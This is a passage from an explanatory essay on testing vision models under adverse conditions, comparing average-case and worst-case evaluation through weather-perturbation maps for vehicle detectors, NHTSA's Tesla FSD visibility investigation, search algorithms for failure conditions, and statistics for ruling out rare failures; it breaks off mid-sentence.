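Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) mapped the performance of three vehicle detectors within the range of conditions as well as at its edges in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. Their method, ALONSO, starts from 7,481 labelled street photographs in KITTI, a standard driving dataset. It adds fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine intensities from 0 to 1. The traffic stays the same in every version, so any change in a detector's score comes from the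 edit. Fog follows the exponential formula with β equal to 0.06 times the intensity. By the 5% definition, visibility is about 50 m at full intensity and about 100 m at half intensity. ALONSO never combines rain with falling snow, a physical constraint that also rules out sleet.

At each setting, Li and colleagues computed one F1 score over all the photographs. F1 combines correct detections (TP), false alarms (FP) and missed vehicles (FN):

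F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A setting passes if F1 is at least 0.65. The ODD argument supports this kind of requirement, which the model must meet in every condition, on average over images. Li and colleagues chose 0.65 because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three detectors reached on the unedited photographs. It isn't a safety standard. A detector that scores 0.65 with equal numbers of misses and false alarms overlooks 35% of the vehicles.

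| Detector | F1, clear | F1, fog 0.5 and low light 1.0 | Settings passed, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

YOLO11s is the best of the three in clear weather and passes in the most settings, but it is the only one that fails in this mixture of fog and darkness. One detector's map mispredicted another's passes and failures 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.95% for a detector's own map under the same testing schedule. A developer who replaces the model therefore can't assume the old ODD still holds.

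Most of the failures came from combinations of factors. When Li and colleagues varied one factor at a time, only 5 of 15 pairings of detector and weather type included any failing setting. With two factors it was 19 of 27, and with three it was 19 of 21. The count could hardly fall, because the larger grids contain the smaller ones. A tester who varies one parameter at a time to avoid implausible combinations would still miss most of these failures. The tester also can't treat the number of settings passed as a share of driving time, because ALONSO gives every setting the same weight, whether it occurs weekly or never.

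Three factors at nine levels each give 729 settings. ALONSO measured about 69 of them on average and estimated the rest, choosing each test to resolve as many uncertain settings as possible. In 188 of 190 runs, it misjudged at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two runs, it missed one of six failing settings and one of thirteen, respectively. Small groups of failing settings are the hardest to find this way, and a worst-case test is meant to find them.

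Li and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries hold in real weather on a new route. Scores also vary a lot between images, which the pooled score does not show. With fog and low light both at 0.25, YOLO11s scored 0.67, 0.40 and 0.67 on three consecutive frames of one drive. It detected the nearest parked vehicle in the first frame and missed it in the next two.

### Changing the domain instead of the model

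With a map like this, a developer can narrow the operational design domain instead of retraining the model. At a low-light intensity of 0.875, YOLO11s drops below the required F1 at a fog intensity of about 0.465, which corresponds to a visibility of roughly 107 m. A developer who had declared the car fit for dark roads with visibility down to 50 m could improve the detector or raise the minimum visibility after dark to, say, 130 m. Raising the minimum increases the lowest accuracy in the domain without changing the model, and few customers will notice the restriction if such nights are rare.

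A worst-case score means little without its operational design domain, because a developer can raise the score by excluding difficult conditions. A buyer comparing two cars should therefore also ask what share of her driving each domain covers. She might also ask who drives in the excluded conditions. If a car stops driving itself in fog, the person who takes over may not see any better, though he can slow down or stay at home.

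Narrowing the operational design domain works best for failures at the edge of a range. For example, a limit on visibility after dark is easy to state and follow. Failures at scattered points within a range require a better model, because a developer cannot practically exclude roads where signs lean 11°, 12° or 23° to the right.

The car or its driver must also recognize when conditions have left the domain. Li and colleagues tried a related task, predicting from a clear photograph which weather settings would make a detector fail on that scene. The predictions were right for 77.76% of settings, and for 81.95% after four tests on the scene itself. Even after those tests, the method wrongly predicted success for 16% of the settings where the detector failed. The method was also given the intensity of the weather, which a car on the road would have to measure.

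### The Tesla investigation

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), can recognise such conditions. FSD relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. Its software is supposed to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million at the start, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

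NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which summarizes the preliminary phase, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. According to NHTSA's opening notice (2026), the new phase will assess whether the system detects degraded visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond.

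NHTSA pressed on even though nine known crashes among millions of vehicles would barely change an average. It argued from how often the conditions occur, not from the principle that a failure counts however rare the condition. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, describes glare, fog and airborne dust as "relatively common during vehicle operation".

The letter also addresses what drivers have been led to rely on. It lists public statements and asks Tesla whether each one is accurate. One is Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", a reply to a post about the system struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Taken literally, his statement means the domain has no limits, and by the ODD argument a single failure in fog would refute it. Tesla's website does state, in a footnote, that FSD requires active supervision and does not make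 the car autonomous.

NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the visibility range or fog density at each distance where Tesla knows it. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The investigation remained open in early December, with no recall announced.

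## Searching for the worst condition

A declared range of fog densities or camera tilts limits where a tester has to look for failures, but doesn't show where they are. The obvious method is to try every condition. In 2017, Engstrom and colleagues nearly did this for rotations and shifts, and compared the result with searches that required less computation. Their classifiers are now old, but the comparison is still useful because the same model's score varied so much with the search method.

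### Grid search

In a grid search, the tester picks evenly spaced values for each parameter and runs the model on every combination. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They used 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, so each image needed 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 runs.

These are the accuracies of their standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes:

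| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Worst of 775 grid points | 2.80% | 31.42% |

A tester who samples conditions would report 61% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and one who runs the grid would report 3%.

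Even the grid can miss failures. Its angles are 2° apart, so it would test the stop sign from the opening example at 12° to the right but skip 11° and 23°. Its shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart, although moving an image by one pixel can change a classifier's answer. True worst-case accuracy over the whole range is therefore at most 31%, and probably lower.

Grids also become impractical as parameters are added. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) uses computer-generated rooms with 69 parameters. A grid with two values for each parameter would contain about 6 × 10²⁰ rooms. At the renderer's speed of 350 rooms a second, drawing them all would take more than 50 billion years.

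### Random tries and the search budget

The simplest alternative is to draw k random conditions for each image and keep the worst result, a method that Engstrom and colleagues call "worst-of-k". Its chance of success depends on the image's failing share, p. The model survives one random condition with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, it survives all k with probability (1 − p)^k, so

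Chance of finding a failure in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Ten tries find a failure with probability 89% if the failing share p is 20%, but only 9.6% if p is 1%. For a 95% chance, the tester needs about 3/p tries, which is roughly 300 if p is 1% and three million if p is one in a million.

The average of (1 − p)^k over all images is the score that a tester with k tries per image should expect to report. With one try, it equals average accuracy. As k grows, it falls towards worst-case accuracy (apart from failures so narrow that they have probability zero). Models A and B, which have the same average accuracy, would score as follows:

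| Random tries per image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% |

Model A can therefore have almost any "worst-case accuracy", depending on how long the tester searches, so the number can't be interpreted unless the tester also reports the search budget.

Ten tries will usually find a failure when the failing share is large. On ImageNet, the average failing share in Engstrom and colleagues' test was about 37%. If every photograph had had that share, ten tries would have cut accuracy to 1%. Accuracy fell only to 48%, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain photographs. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, show similar unevenness with two pictures of birds. When they rotated the first, a network took it for an airplane, a cat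 or a dog, depending on the angle. It recognised the second at all the same angles. Zhong and colleagues also found that when an image has a large failing share, a network's answers on altered copies of it tend to scatter over many classes. A tester could use that scatter to decide which images to give more tries.

### Why gradient steps did worse than ten random tries

Attacks that alter pixels usually follow the gradient of the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. In principle, the same method works on rotations and shifts. The search starts at a random angle and shift, calculates how a small change in each would affect the loss, adjusts them in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 such steps per image. This fooled the model about as often as trying one random setting, and far less often than trying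 ten.

The loss has many low peaks where a search can get stuck. Suppose the stop-sign classifier becomes slightly less sure at 5°, recovers at 8° and fails at 12°. A search that starts at 3° climbs to 5° and stays there, because every small step away lowers the loss. Ten random tries land in different places, and one may be close to 12°. On handwritten digits, Engstrom and colleagues found fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives the search no direction.

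Searches over pixels seldom get stuck in this way, which seems to be because they have far more parameters to adjust. A rotation and shift have only three, while an ImageNet picture has about 268,000 pixel values, so there is nearly always some way to change the pixels that raises the loss further.

A gradient-based search would have overstated the ImageNet classifier's worst-case accuracy by at least 32 percentage points. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this kind of gap a model's "obscurity" to a search. They found it in published defences against pixel changes. One defence had 75% accuracy in a replication of its original test but 0% under a stronger search. Testing more images doesn't remove the error, because a search can undercount failures but not overcount them.

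### The Adversarial Examiner

Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, proposed a search that, unlike random tries, chooses each condition based on the results so far. They compare a fixed test set to a standardised exam and their method to an interview, in which the examiner can follow up a weak answer.

Their argument for testing the worst case starts from a driving test with a million ordinary images and one image of a baby in front of the car. A model that never brakes gets every image right except the one with the baby. This is a good objection to plain accuracy, but it doesn't show that the worst case should replace it. An average that counts hitting the baby as being as bad as ten million needless stops would also give the model a bad score. Their own score might not, because they draw objects at random and then search for the worst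 lighting and viewpoint for each. If babies are one object in a million, they still get a millionth of the weight.

A better argument for searching is that no fixed test set can include every combination of object position, lighting, camera and the many other factors that affect a picture. Different models also fail on different combinations, and a search that adapts to the model can concentrate its tries near that model's weaknesses.

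Shu and colleagues built two such searches. The first, Bayesian optimisation, works like this:

1. Test the model under two random conditions.
2. Fit a statistical model that estimates the loss at every untested condition, with an uncertainty for each estimate.
3. Test the condition with the highest value of estimate plus a multiple of the uncertainty.
4. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2.

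Suppose the estimated loss is 0.5 ± 0.1 at a tilt of 10° and 0.3 ± 0.4 at 25°. If the search adds twice the uncertainty to each estimate, the totals are 0.7 and 1.1, so it tests 25° next. This rule favors conditions where the estimated loss is high or uncertain, which helps the search move away from a local maximum that is lower than the worst loss.

The second search uses reinforcement learning. A small neural network proposes a condition one parameter at a time, choosing among 100 values for each, and receives the tested model's loss as its reward. Training makes the choices that led to high losses more likely, so the proposed conditions are nearly random at first and gradually concentrate on bad ones.

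Shu and colleagues tried both on classifiers of computer-rendered objects in 55 categories. The searches controlled nine parameters of lighting and viewpoint, while chance decided the direction of the sun. The table gives the average probability that one classifier, AlexNet, assigned to the right category:

| Search steps | Bayesian optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 64% |
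| 100 | 44% | 66% |
| 300 | 30% | 19% |
| 500 | 25% | 2% |

After 100 steps, reinforcement learning had found no damaging conditions, and a tester who stopped there would have thought the classifier robust. By 500 steps, it was finding much harsher conditions than Bayesian optimisation. The comparison isn't quite fair, because reinforcement learning used batches of 32 conditions. The procedure also scores the last condition tried instead of the worst one found, which may understate what Bayesian optimisation achieved.

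In another experiment, they trained a classifier only on views within 30° of horizontal. As expected, the search found failures in views from above and below. Any tester can repeat this check by giving a model a known weakness and seeing whether the search finds it.

### A million tries with six searches

Nugent and Deng compared searches on a much larger scale. They wrote programs that turn a list of numbers into a picture and its correct answer. One program, with 49 parameters, draws a person in a furnished room, and a network estimates where the person's joints are. Another, with 25 parameters, draws a wavy surface, and the network estimates which way each part of it faces. Each search could try a million pictures per network, and its score was the largest error it found.

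Several recent studies use a search called CMA-ES. It draws a batch of conditions from a normal distribution, ranks them by loss, shifts the distribution towards the worst ones, stretches it in the direction in which they lie, and repeats. In the table, TuRBO is a form of Bayesian optimisation, and the genetic algorithm mixes and mutates the worst conditions found so far. DIRECT-L splits the range into progressively smaller boxes and tests the centre of each.

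| Search | Largest surface error | Largest joint error |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 8° | 198 mm |
| DIRECT-L | 3° | 81 mm |
| CMA-ES | 43° | 513 mm |
| Genetic algorithm | 39° | 674 mm |
| TuRBO | 34° | 711 mm |

These are averages over five networks trained on random pictures, whose median errors were 0.9° and 16 mm. Because there were so many parameters, a million random tries found no errors close to the worst ones. Across 100 networks and four tasks, no search method always found the worst picture. CMA-ES found it for 45 networks, three other methods found it for the remaining 55, and random draws and DIRECT-L found it for none.

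A particular search method can also miss a model's failures. Nugent and Deng trained other networks on difficult pictures that CMA-ES selected during training. On a task of finding chairs in a simple room, the largest loss CMA-ES then found on these networks was only 0.07, compared with 0.69 for guessing. A tester who used only CMA-ES would have thought the networks almost faultless, but random draws found a loss of 0.38 and TuRBO found 1.71. The largest loss rose to 2.16 when Nugent and Deng also tried the pictures on which other networks had failed.

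But the training did make them more robust. It cut the largest joint-position error that any search found from 742 mm to 389 mm, while the median error rose from 16 mm to 27 mm.

The way a tester defines the parameters also matters. In an early version of the chair program, moving an object slightly also changed its colour unpredictably. This hid failures from adaptive searches, which rely on similar settings being similarly difficult. A tester also cannot know when to stop. Nugent and Deng prove that some of their searches, including random draws, will eventually get arbitrarily close to the worst case. But they also prove that, for any number of tries, there can be a model whose large failure appears only later.

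Each search misses different failures, so it makes sense to combine several. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) explains that a tester should count an image as wrong if any search succeeds on it, and only then average over images. Taking the highest error rate from the separate searches can understate the failures. If one search defeats the model on half the images and another defeats it on the other half, the higher of the two error rates is 50%, although the model fails on every image.

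A tester should report the range, the searches and the number of tries per image along with the score. Ideally, the report should also graph the score against the number of tries. If the curve is still falling at the end, the search was too short, but a flat curve doesn't prove that the search was long enough.

### When a found failure counts

Suppose glare makes a sign unreadable in one condition out of a thousand. If a tester samples conditions at random, this lowers average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a thorough search finds the glare on every image, so the worst-case accuracy is zero. Searching for the highest loss tends to select unusable images like these, and it can select implausible weather for the same reason.

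People must still be able to label the image correctly. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) describes "accidental" viewpoints, such as one that hides the structure of a painting. A classifier's failure to name an object from such an angle is uninformative. Shu and colleagues required that people could still recognise every object, yet barrels and bowls were among their weakest categories because both look like plain round shapes from below. A person might confuse them too. Nugent and Deng prevented some of these cases, for example by not letting furniture hide all but the legs of a chair. When testers can't prevent such cases, they can show the images they find to people who haven't seen the originals and discard any that those people also get wrong.

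The tester must rule out failures caused by the way the picture was made. Rotating a photograph cuts off its corners and leaves black triangles in their place, which a tilted camera would not do. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the lost corners mattered by surrounding each image with a black border wide enough that rotation removed nothing. Grid accuracy on ImageNet was still only 15%, so lost corners were not the explanation. The black filling is harder to rule out, because accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a model with black filling and tested it with mirrored filling, or the reverse. Qiu and colleagues avoided the issue by turning photographs only by multiples of 90°, which leaves no gaps but gives weak evidence about a camera tilted by 11°. For small angles, a tester can start from a wider photograph and crop it after rotation. The best check is to tilt a real camera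 to the angles that the search found.

The error must also affect what the whole system does. A car that stores the signs it has read can tolerate a few misread frames, but not an error that lasts for the whole approach. A search over single photographs scores both cases the same. To tell them apart, the tester has to run the search on the whole system and count a failure only when the car does something wrong.

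Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) faced this problem with robot arms in *Eva-VLA*. A robot can pick up a cup in several ways, so a change in its movements doesn't mean it will fail. They therefore gave their search a small reward for changing the robot's movements, to guide it, and a much larger one for making the robot fail the task.

### Searches on current models

Liu and colleagues used CMA-ES on models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions, running 50 rounds of ten settings each in simulation. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) used 300 trials of Bayesian optimisation to find the most harmful colour, brightness, height and width of a spotlight. The table shows how often the robots completed their tasks. The π0.5 and OpenVLA figures are from Liu and colleagues, and the SmolVLA figures are from one of Watanabe and colleagues'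 three groups of tasks.

| Model and perturbation | Normal conditions | Random | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, object orientation | 96.0% | 65.0% | 14.0% |
| π0.5, lighting | 96.0% | 95.0% | 88.0% |
| OpenVLA, lighting | 76.5% | 62.0% | 37.0% |
| SmolVLA, spotlight | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA trained on altered colours, spotlight | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |

The gap in π0.5's failure rate between random and searched conditions is 51 percentage points with turned objects but only 7 with changed lighting. The larger gap may partly reflect impossible tasks, because the search could turn objects to any angle, including upside down. At least some of the tasks were possible, since training π0.5 on the scenes the search found reduced its failure rate from 85.8% to 56.8%.

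Random spotlights made ordinary SmolVLA fail more than nine times in ten, so a tester who sampled them would have rejected it without searching for the worst one. The failures also occurred with a real arm and a real lamp. Watanabe and colleagues chose the most harmful of several settings found in simulation, and success at putting a red ball in a bin fell from 67.5% to zero over 40 trials.

Training on randomly altered colours closed the gap in simulation, but it also taught the model to ignore colour, which was not visible in either score. When the real robot had to choose between a red ball and a blue one under ordinary light, it succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for the model without this training. Watanabe and colleagues then varied saturation and brightness during training but kept hue fixed. Success rose to 95.0% in ordinary light and 88.8% under the harmful spotlight.

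Studies that search for the worst weather also report large drops in accuracy for vision-language models. In *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the search algorithm CMA-ES to adjust the density, length, direction and blur of raindrops, together with patches of light. Four versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, were right on 93% to 98% of clear images and 35% to 58% of rainy ones. Hu and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks but not with random rain, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the search and how much from the rain. The rain layer could also make up as much as 70% of the blended image. They penalised large changes, but that doesn't guarantee that people can still recognise what the image shows.

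Nugent and Deng also ran CMA-ES on recent specialised vision models. SAM 3D Body, which estimates a person's posture, had a median joint error of 68 mm, and the worst error found after 100,000 tries was 1,020 mm. For SAM 3, which outlines whatever object the user names, the worst loss was more than 270 times the median on both chair tasks. Neither model had trained on these simple computer-drawn scenes. Some of the worst scenes are hard for people too, but the worst scenes for posture and for chairs in a crowded room look easier.

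None of these searches covers the large commercial vision-language models. Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 at fixed angles without searching for the worst one. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains an examiner to search for questions that a vision-language model gets wrong, but the examiner doesn't alter the weather or the camera angle.

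## Sampling conditions and the limits of sampling

Sampling avoids most of the difficulties of searching. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 pairs of image and condition at random, and the model is right on 950. The estimated average accuracy is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 percentage points either way. The interval is just as narrow for Nugent and Deng's 69 parameters as for a rotation and a shift, and random draws can't get stuck on a local peak. But the tester has to choose a distribution to draw from, and can learn almost nothing from 1,000 draws about a failure that happens once in a million frames.

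### Where the distribution comes from

A tester who doesn't know how often each condition occurs may draw evenly from the whole range. For the stop sign in the opening example, which the classifier misread at three of 61 angles, this gives an average accuracy of 95%. Real signs mostly stand close to upright. If their tilts follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5°, about 1.2% of signs lean 11° or 12° to the right and almost none lean 23°, so the same 61 answers give an accuracy of 98.8%. If a faulty bracket makes the signs lean about 12° to the right, with a standard deviation of 2°, those answers give an accuracy of 63%.

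Sampling all conditions equally can make a model look better or worse than it will be in use, where some conditions are more common than others. A tester who keeps the result for each condition, not just the overall average, can recompute the average for any distribution of conditions without running the model again.

Weather records and driving logs are better sources of frequencies than an even spread, but neither measures exactly how often drivers meet each condition. Weather records cover all hours, so if fog mostly forms before dawn, when few people drive, a town with fog in 2% of its hours may have it in far less than 2% of its driving. Logs from a test fleet do measure driving, but only in the cities and seasons to which the company sent its cars. Frequencies also depend on whether they are measured by camera frames or kilometres, because traffic that crawls through snow produces more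 frames per kilometre than traffic on a clear road.

### ImageNet-C and its weights

The standard average-case benchmark for image classifiers has long been ImageNet-C, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* introduced in 2019 as an alternative to testing against an adversary. It defines robustness as

Corruption robustness = E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

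Here f is the classifier, y is the right answer for image x, and c is a corruption such as fog or motion blur. The expectation is over a distribution of corruptions meant to approximate how often each occurs in the real world. This is average accuracy as defined earlier, with c in place of θ.

ImageNet-C's score gives equal weight to each type of corruption and each level of severity, regardless of how often they occur in the real world. The benchmark applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the same photographs. For each type, the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five levels and divides by the total for AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The final score is the mean of the 15 ratios, so frost on the lens counts as much as a change in daylight.

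Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to adjust for some corruptions being harder than others, but it also gives more weight to the corruptions AlexNet handles better. Suppose AlexNet gets 50% of brightened images wrong and 90% of noisy ones. An extra percentage point of error on brightened images then worsens a model's score 1.8 times as much as one on noisy images.

A benchmark can also count nearly the same thing twice. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) says that two corruptions overlap when models' robustness to one is correlated with their robustness to the other. ImageNet-C includes both Gaussian noise and shot noise, two kinds of grain that appear in dim light. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to these two across 24 models.

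ImageNet-C is still a reasonable way to compare classifiers in research, where no particular camera's conditions could supply the weights. But its score doesn't predict how often a classifier will make errors on images from a given camera.

### Two studies of neighbouring video frames

When an object in a video moves slightly, the camera shakes or the light shifts, the next frame is a naturally perturbed copy of the last, with no simulation needed. Two studies from 2019 used such frames and reached very different figures.

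Gu and colleagues chose one frame from each of a set of YouTube clips and extracted the five frames before it and the five after, at 15 frames a second. For the chosen frames that the model got right, they measured how often it was also right on a frame a given number of steps away. According to *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019), the best classifiers lost about 3% on frames up to 0.3 seconds away.

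Shankar and colleagues looked at up to ten frames on each side, which also covers about 0.3 seconds, and counted an image as wrong if the model failed on any of them. They report median drops in accuracy of 16 percentage points on one set of videos and 10 on another. (The results they list for individual models give a median nearer 15 for the second set.)

The two ways of scoring can produce such a gap from the same errors. Suppose a model gets a chosen frame right in each of 100 videos but fails on 3% of the 2,000 surrounding frames (20 per video), which is 60 frames. Shankar and colleagues' score falls by 3 points if all 60 failures are in three videos, and by 60 points if each is in a different video. It falls by 16 points if the failures are spread over 16 videos, with about four in each.

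The data also differed, though Shankar and colleagues' second set uses some of the same YouTube frames as Gu and colleagues' study. Four experts reviewed the frames in both of Shankar and colleagues' sets. They discarded about a fifth of the pairs because the frames looked too different or had the wrong label, and added missing labels to 41% of the chosen YouTube frames. The review reduced the drop by less than two points on each set for the one classifier compared with and without it. Cleaner data therefore can't explain why Shankar and colleagues found larger drops.

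Training explains part of the gap. Most of Shankar and colleagues' models had never trained on video frames, while all of Gu and colleagues' had. The best model that Shankar and colleagues trained on the YouTube frames lost 8.2 points, so the fairest comparison is probably 3% against about 8 points. They attribute the rest mainly to their stricter score, which seems right.

They also tested every model on the same frame from each video, the one that most models got wrong. Accuracy still fell substantially, but by less than when each model was tested on its own worst frame. Some of the loss therefore comes from frames that are hard for many models, and some from weaknesses specific to individual models.

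Attacks that alter pixels slightly would find almost none of the failures that occur between neighbouring video frames. Gu and colleagues found that the largest change in any pixel between frames 66 milliseconds apart averaged 213 brightness levels out of 255, while typical attacks allow at most 16. Fewer than 0.01% of the frame pairs on which a model went from right to wrong were within that limit. Robustness to small shifts of the image was a much better predictor of robustness to neighbouring frames (correlation 0.97), so a tester without suitable video could use shifts instead.

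Real video still doesn't settle the question of frequencies. People who upload clips to YouTube tend to point the camera at their subject, and a car's camera records whatever is in front of the car.

### Random and worst shifts of the same images

Shifman and Weiss reported average and worst-case scores for the same models and the same 1,000 images, so differences in data can't affect the comparison. They imitated a small turn of the camera by taking slightly different crops from a larger photograph. The average score is the share of cases in which a random shift leaves the model's answer unchanged. The worst-case score is the share of images for which no allowed shift changes the answer.

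| Model | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Random shift, up to 9 pixels | Worst shift, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |

Widening the range from one pixel to nine barely affects the random score but lowers the worst-case score by 9 to 20 points, partly because there are more shifts to search. Allowing up to one pixel in each direction gives nine positions, counting the original, and allowing up to nine pixels gives 361.

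The figure quoted at the start, that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the internal representations of about 40% of images, was also a worst-case result. A random one-pixel shift significantly changed them for about 15% of images with DINOv2 and 18% with OpenCLIP. These rates are still alarming for such a small change, but 40% is more than twice the chance that a slight nudge of the camera matters.

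Shifman and Weiss's two scores measure stability rather than accuracy. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture would get 100% on both, and a shift that corrects a mistake counts against the model. Stability matters most when the original answer was right.

### Consistency in Humanity's First Exam

The same gap appears in the best current models, in a benchmark that has nothing to do with weather. For Humanity's First Exam, with its families of four variants, Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times. From the number of right answers, c, they estimated the chance that four answers picked from the six would all be right:

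Chance of four right answers = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the c right answers. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 83% on single tries but 5/15, or 33%, when four tries must all be correct. The family's score is the product of the results for its four variants.

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | Four tries at each of four variants |
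|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Repeating a question barely lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's score, because when the model gets a question wrong once, it nearly always gets it wrong again. If its 16 answers per family were independent and each had a 97.8% chance of being right, it would answer all 16 correctly for only 70% of families, instead of 92.4%. Its results on different variants are closer to independent. Four independent questions, each with a 97.5% chance of a right answer, would give 90%, which is close to the actual score. Kelly and colleagues found the same for other leading models, where failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns more from new variants than from repeats.

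The models did worse on questions with images, which make up 316 of the 544. The top nine models scored between 64% and 89% on the strict measure for families with images, compared with 83% to 97% for families with text alone. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its strict score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

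These results are indirect evidence about natural perturbations. The variants change the wording of a question or the layout of a picture, and sometimes change the right answer. An AI model generated most of the pictures. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that earlier models had failed, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. There is no human score to compare with the strict one. People answered one question from each family, once each, and were right 90.8% of the time, so they might well also miss some if they answered 16 in a row.

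### How many tests rule out a rare failure

The worst-of-k formula also shows what a clean run of random tests can prove. If a model's true failure rate were p, it would pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the tester needs that chance to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

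| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

A single failure during the tests raises the requirement from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

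*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, disputes this way of counting. It argues that nobody would develop a car without taking precautions first, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. It still describes the simple calculation as worthwhile, because people continue to claim great safety on far too little evidence. The calculation assumes the best case, in which nothing changes and all past driving remains relevant, and a new version of the software breaks that assumption.

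Testing on rendered images is much faster than driving test miles. Nugent and Deng's renderer, which produces 350 pictures a second, would take 99 days to produce three billion. But the results would hold only for the simulator's distribution of images. If the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that occurs once in ten million frames, three billion tests without a failure provide no evidence about that glare.

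### Carlini and colleagues' case for searching

Carlini and colleagues cite this weakness of random testing as a reason to search for the worst case. If one system never fails and another fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. A search directed at failures might find the failure. They also grant that attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars, so for cars this argument matters more than the security argument.

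Carlini and colleagues also give a scientific reason for worst-case testing without an attacker. On many benchmarks, models do about as well as people, but a search for worst-case inputs can often reduce the models' accuracy to that of random guessing, while people's accuracy falls far less. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that models make decisions in a fundamentally different way from people. On this view, the stop-sign classifier's failure at 12° is informative even if no sign ever leans that far, because a person who can read the sign at 10° can read it at 12°. This is a good reason for researchers to run such tests, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between cars.

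For a buyer, the stronger point is how often a deployed model runs. A million cars that each drive for one hour a day and process ten frames a second produce

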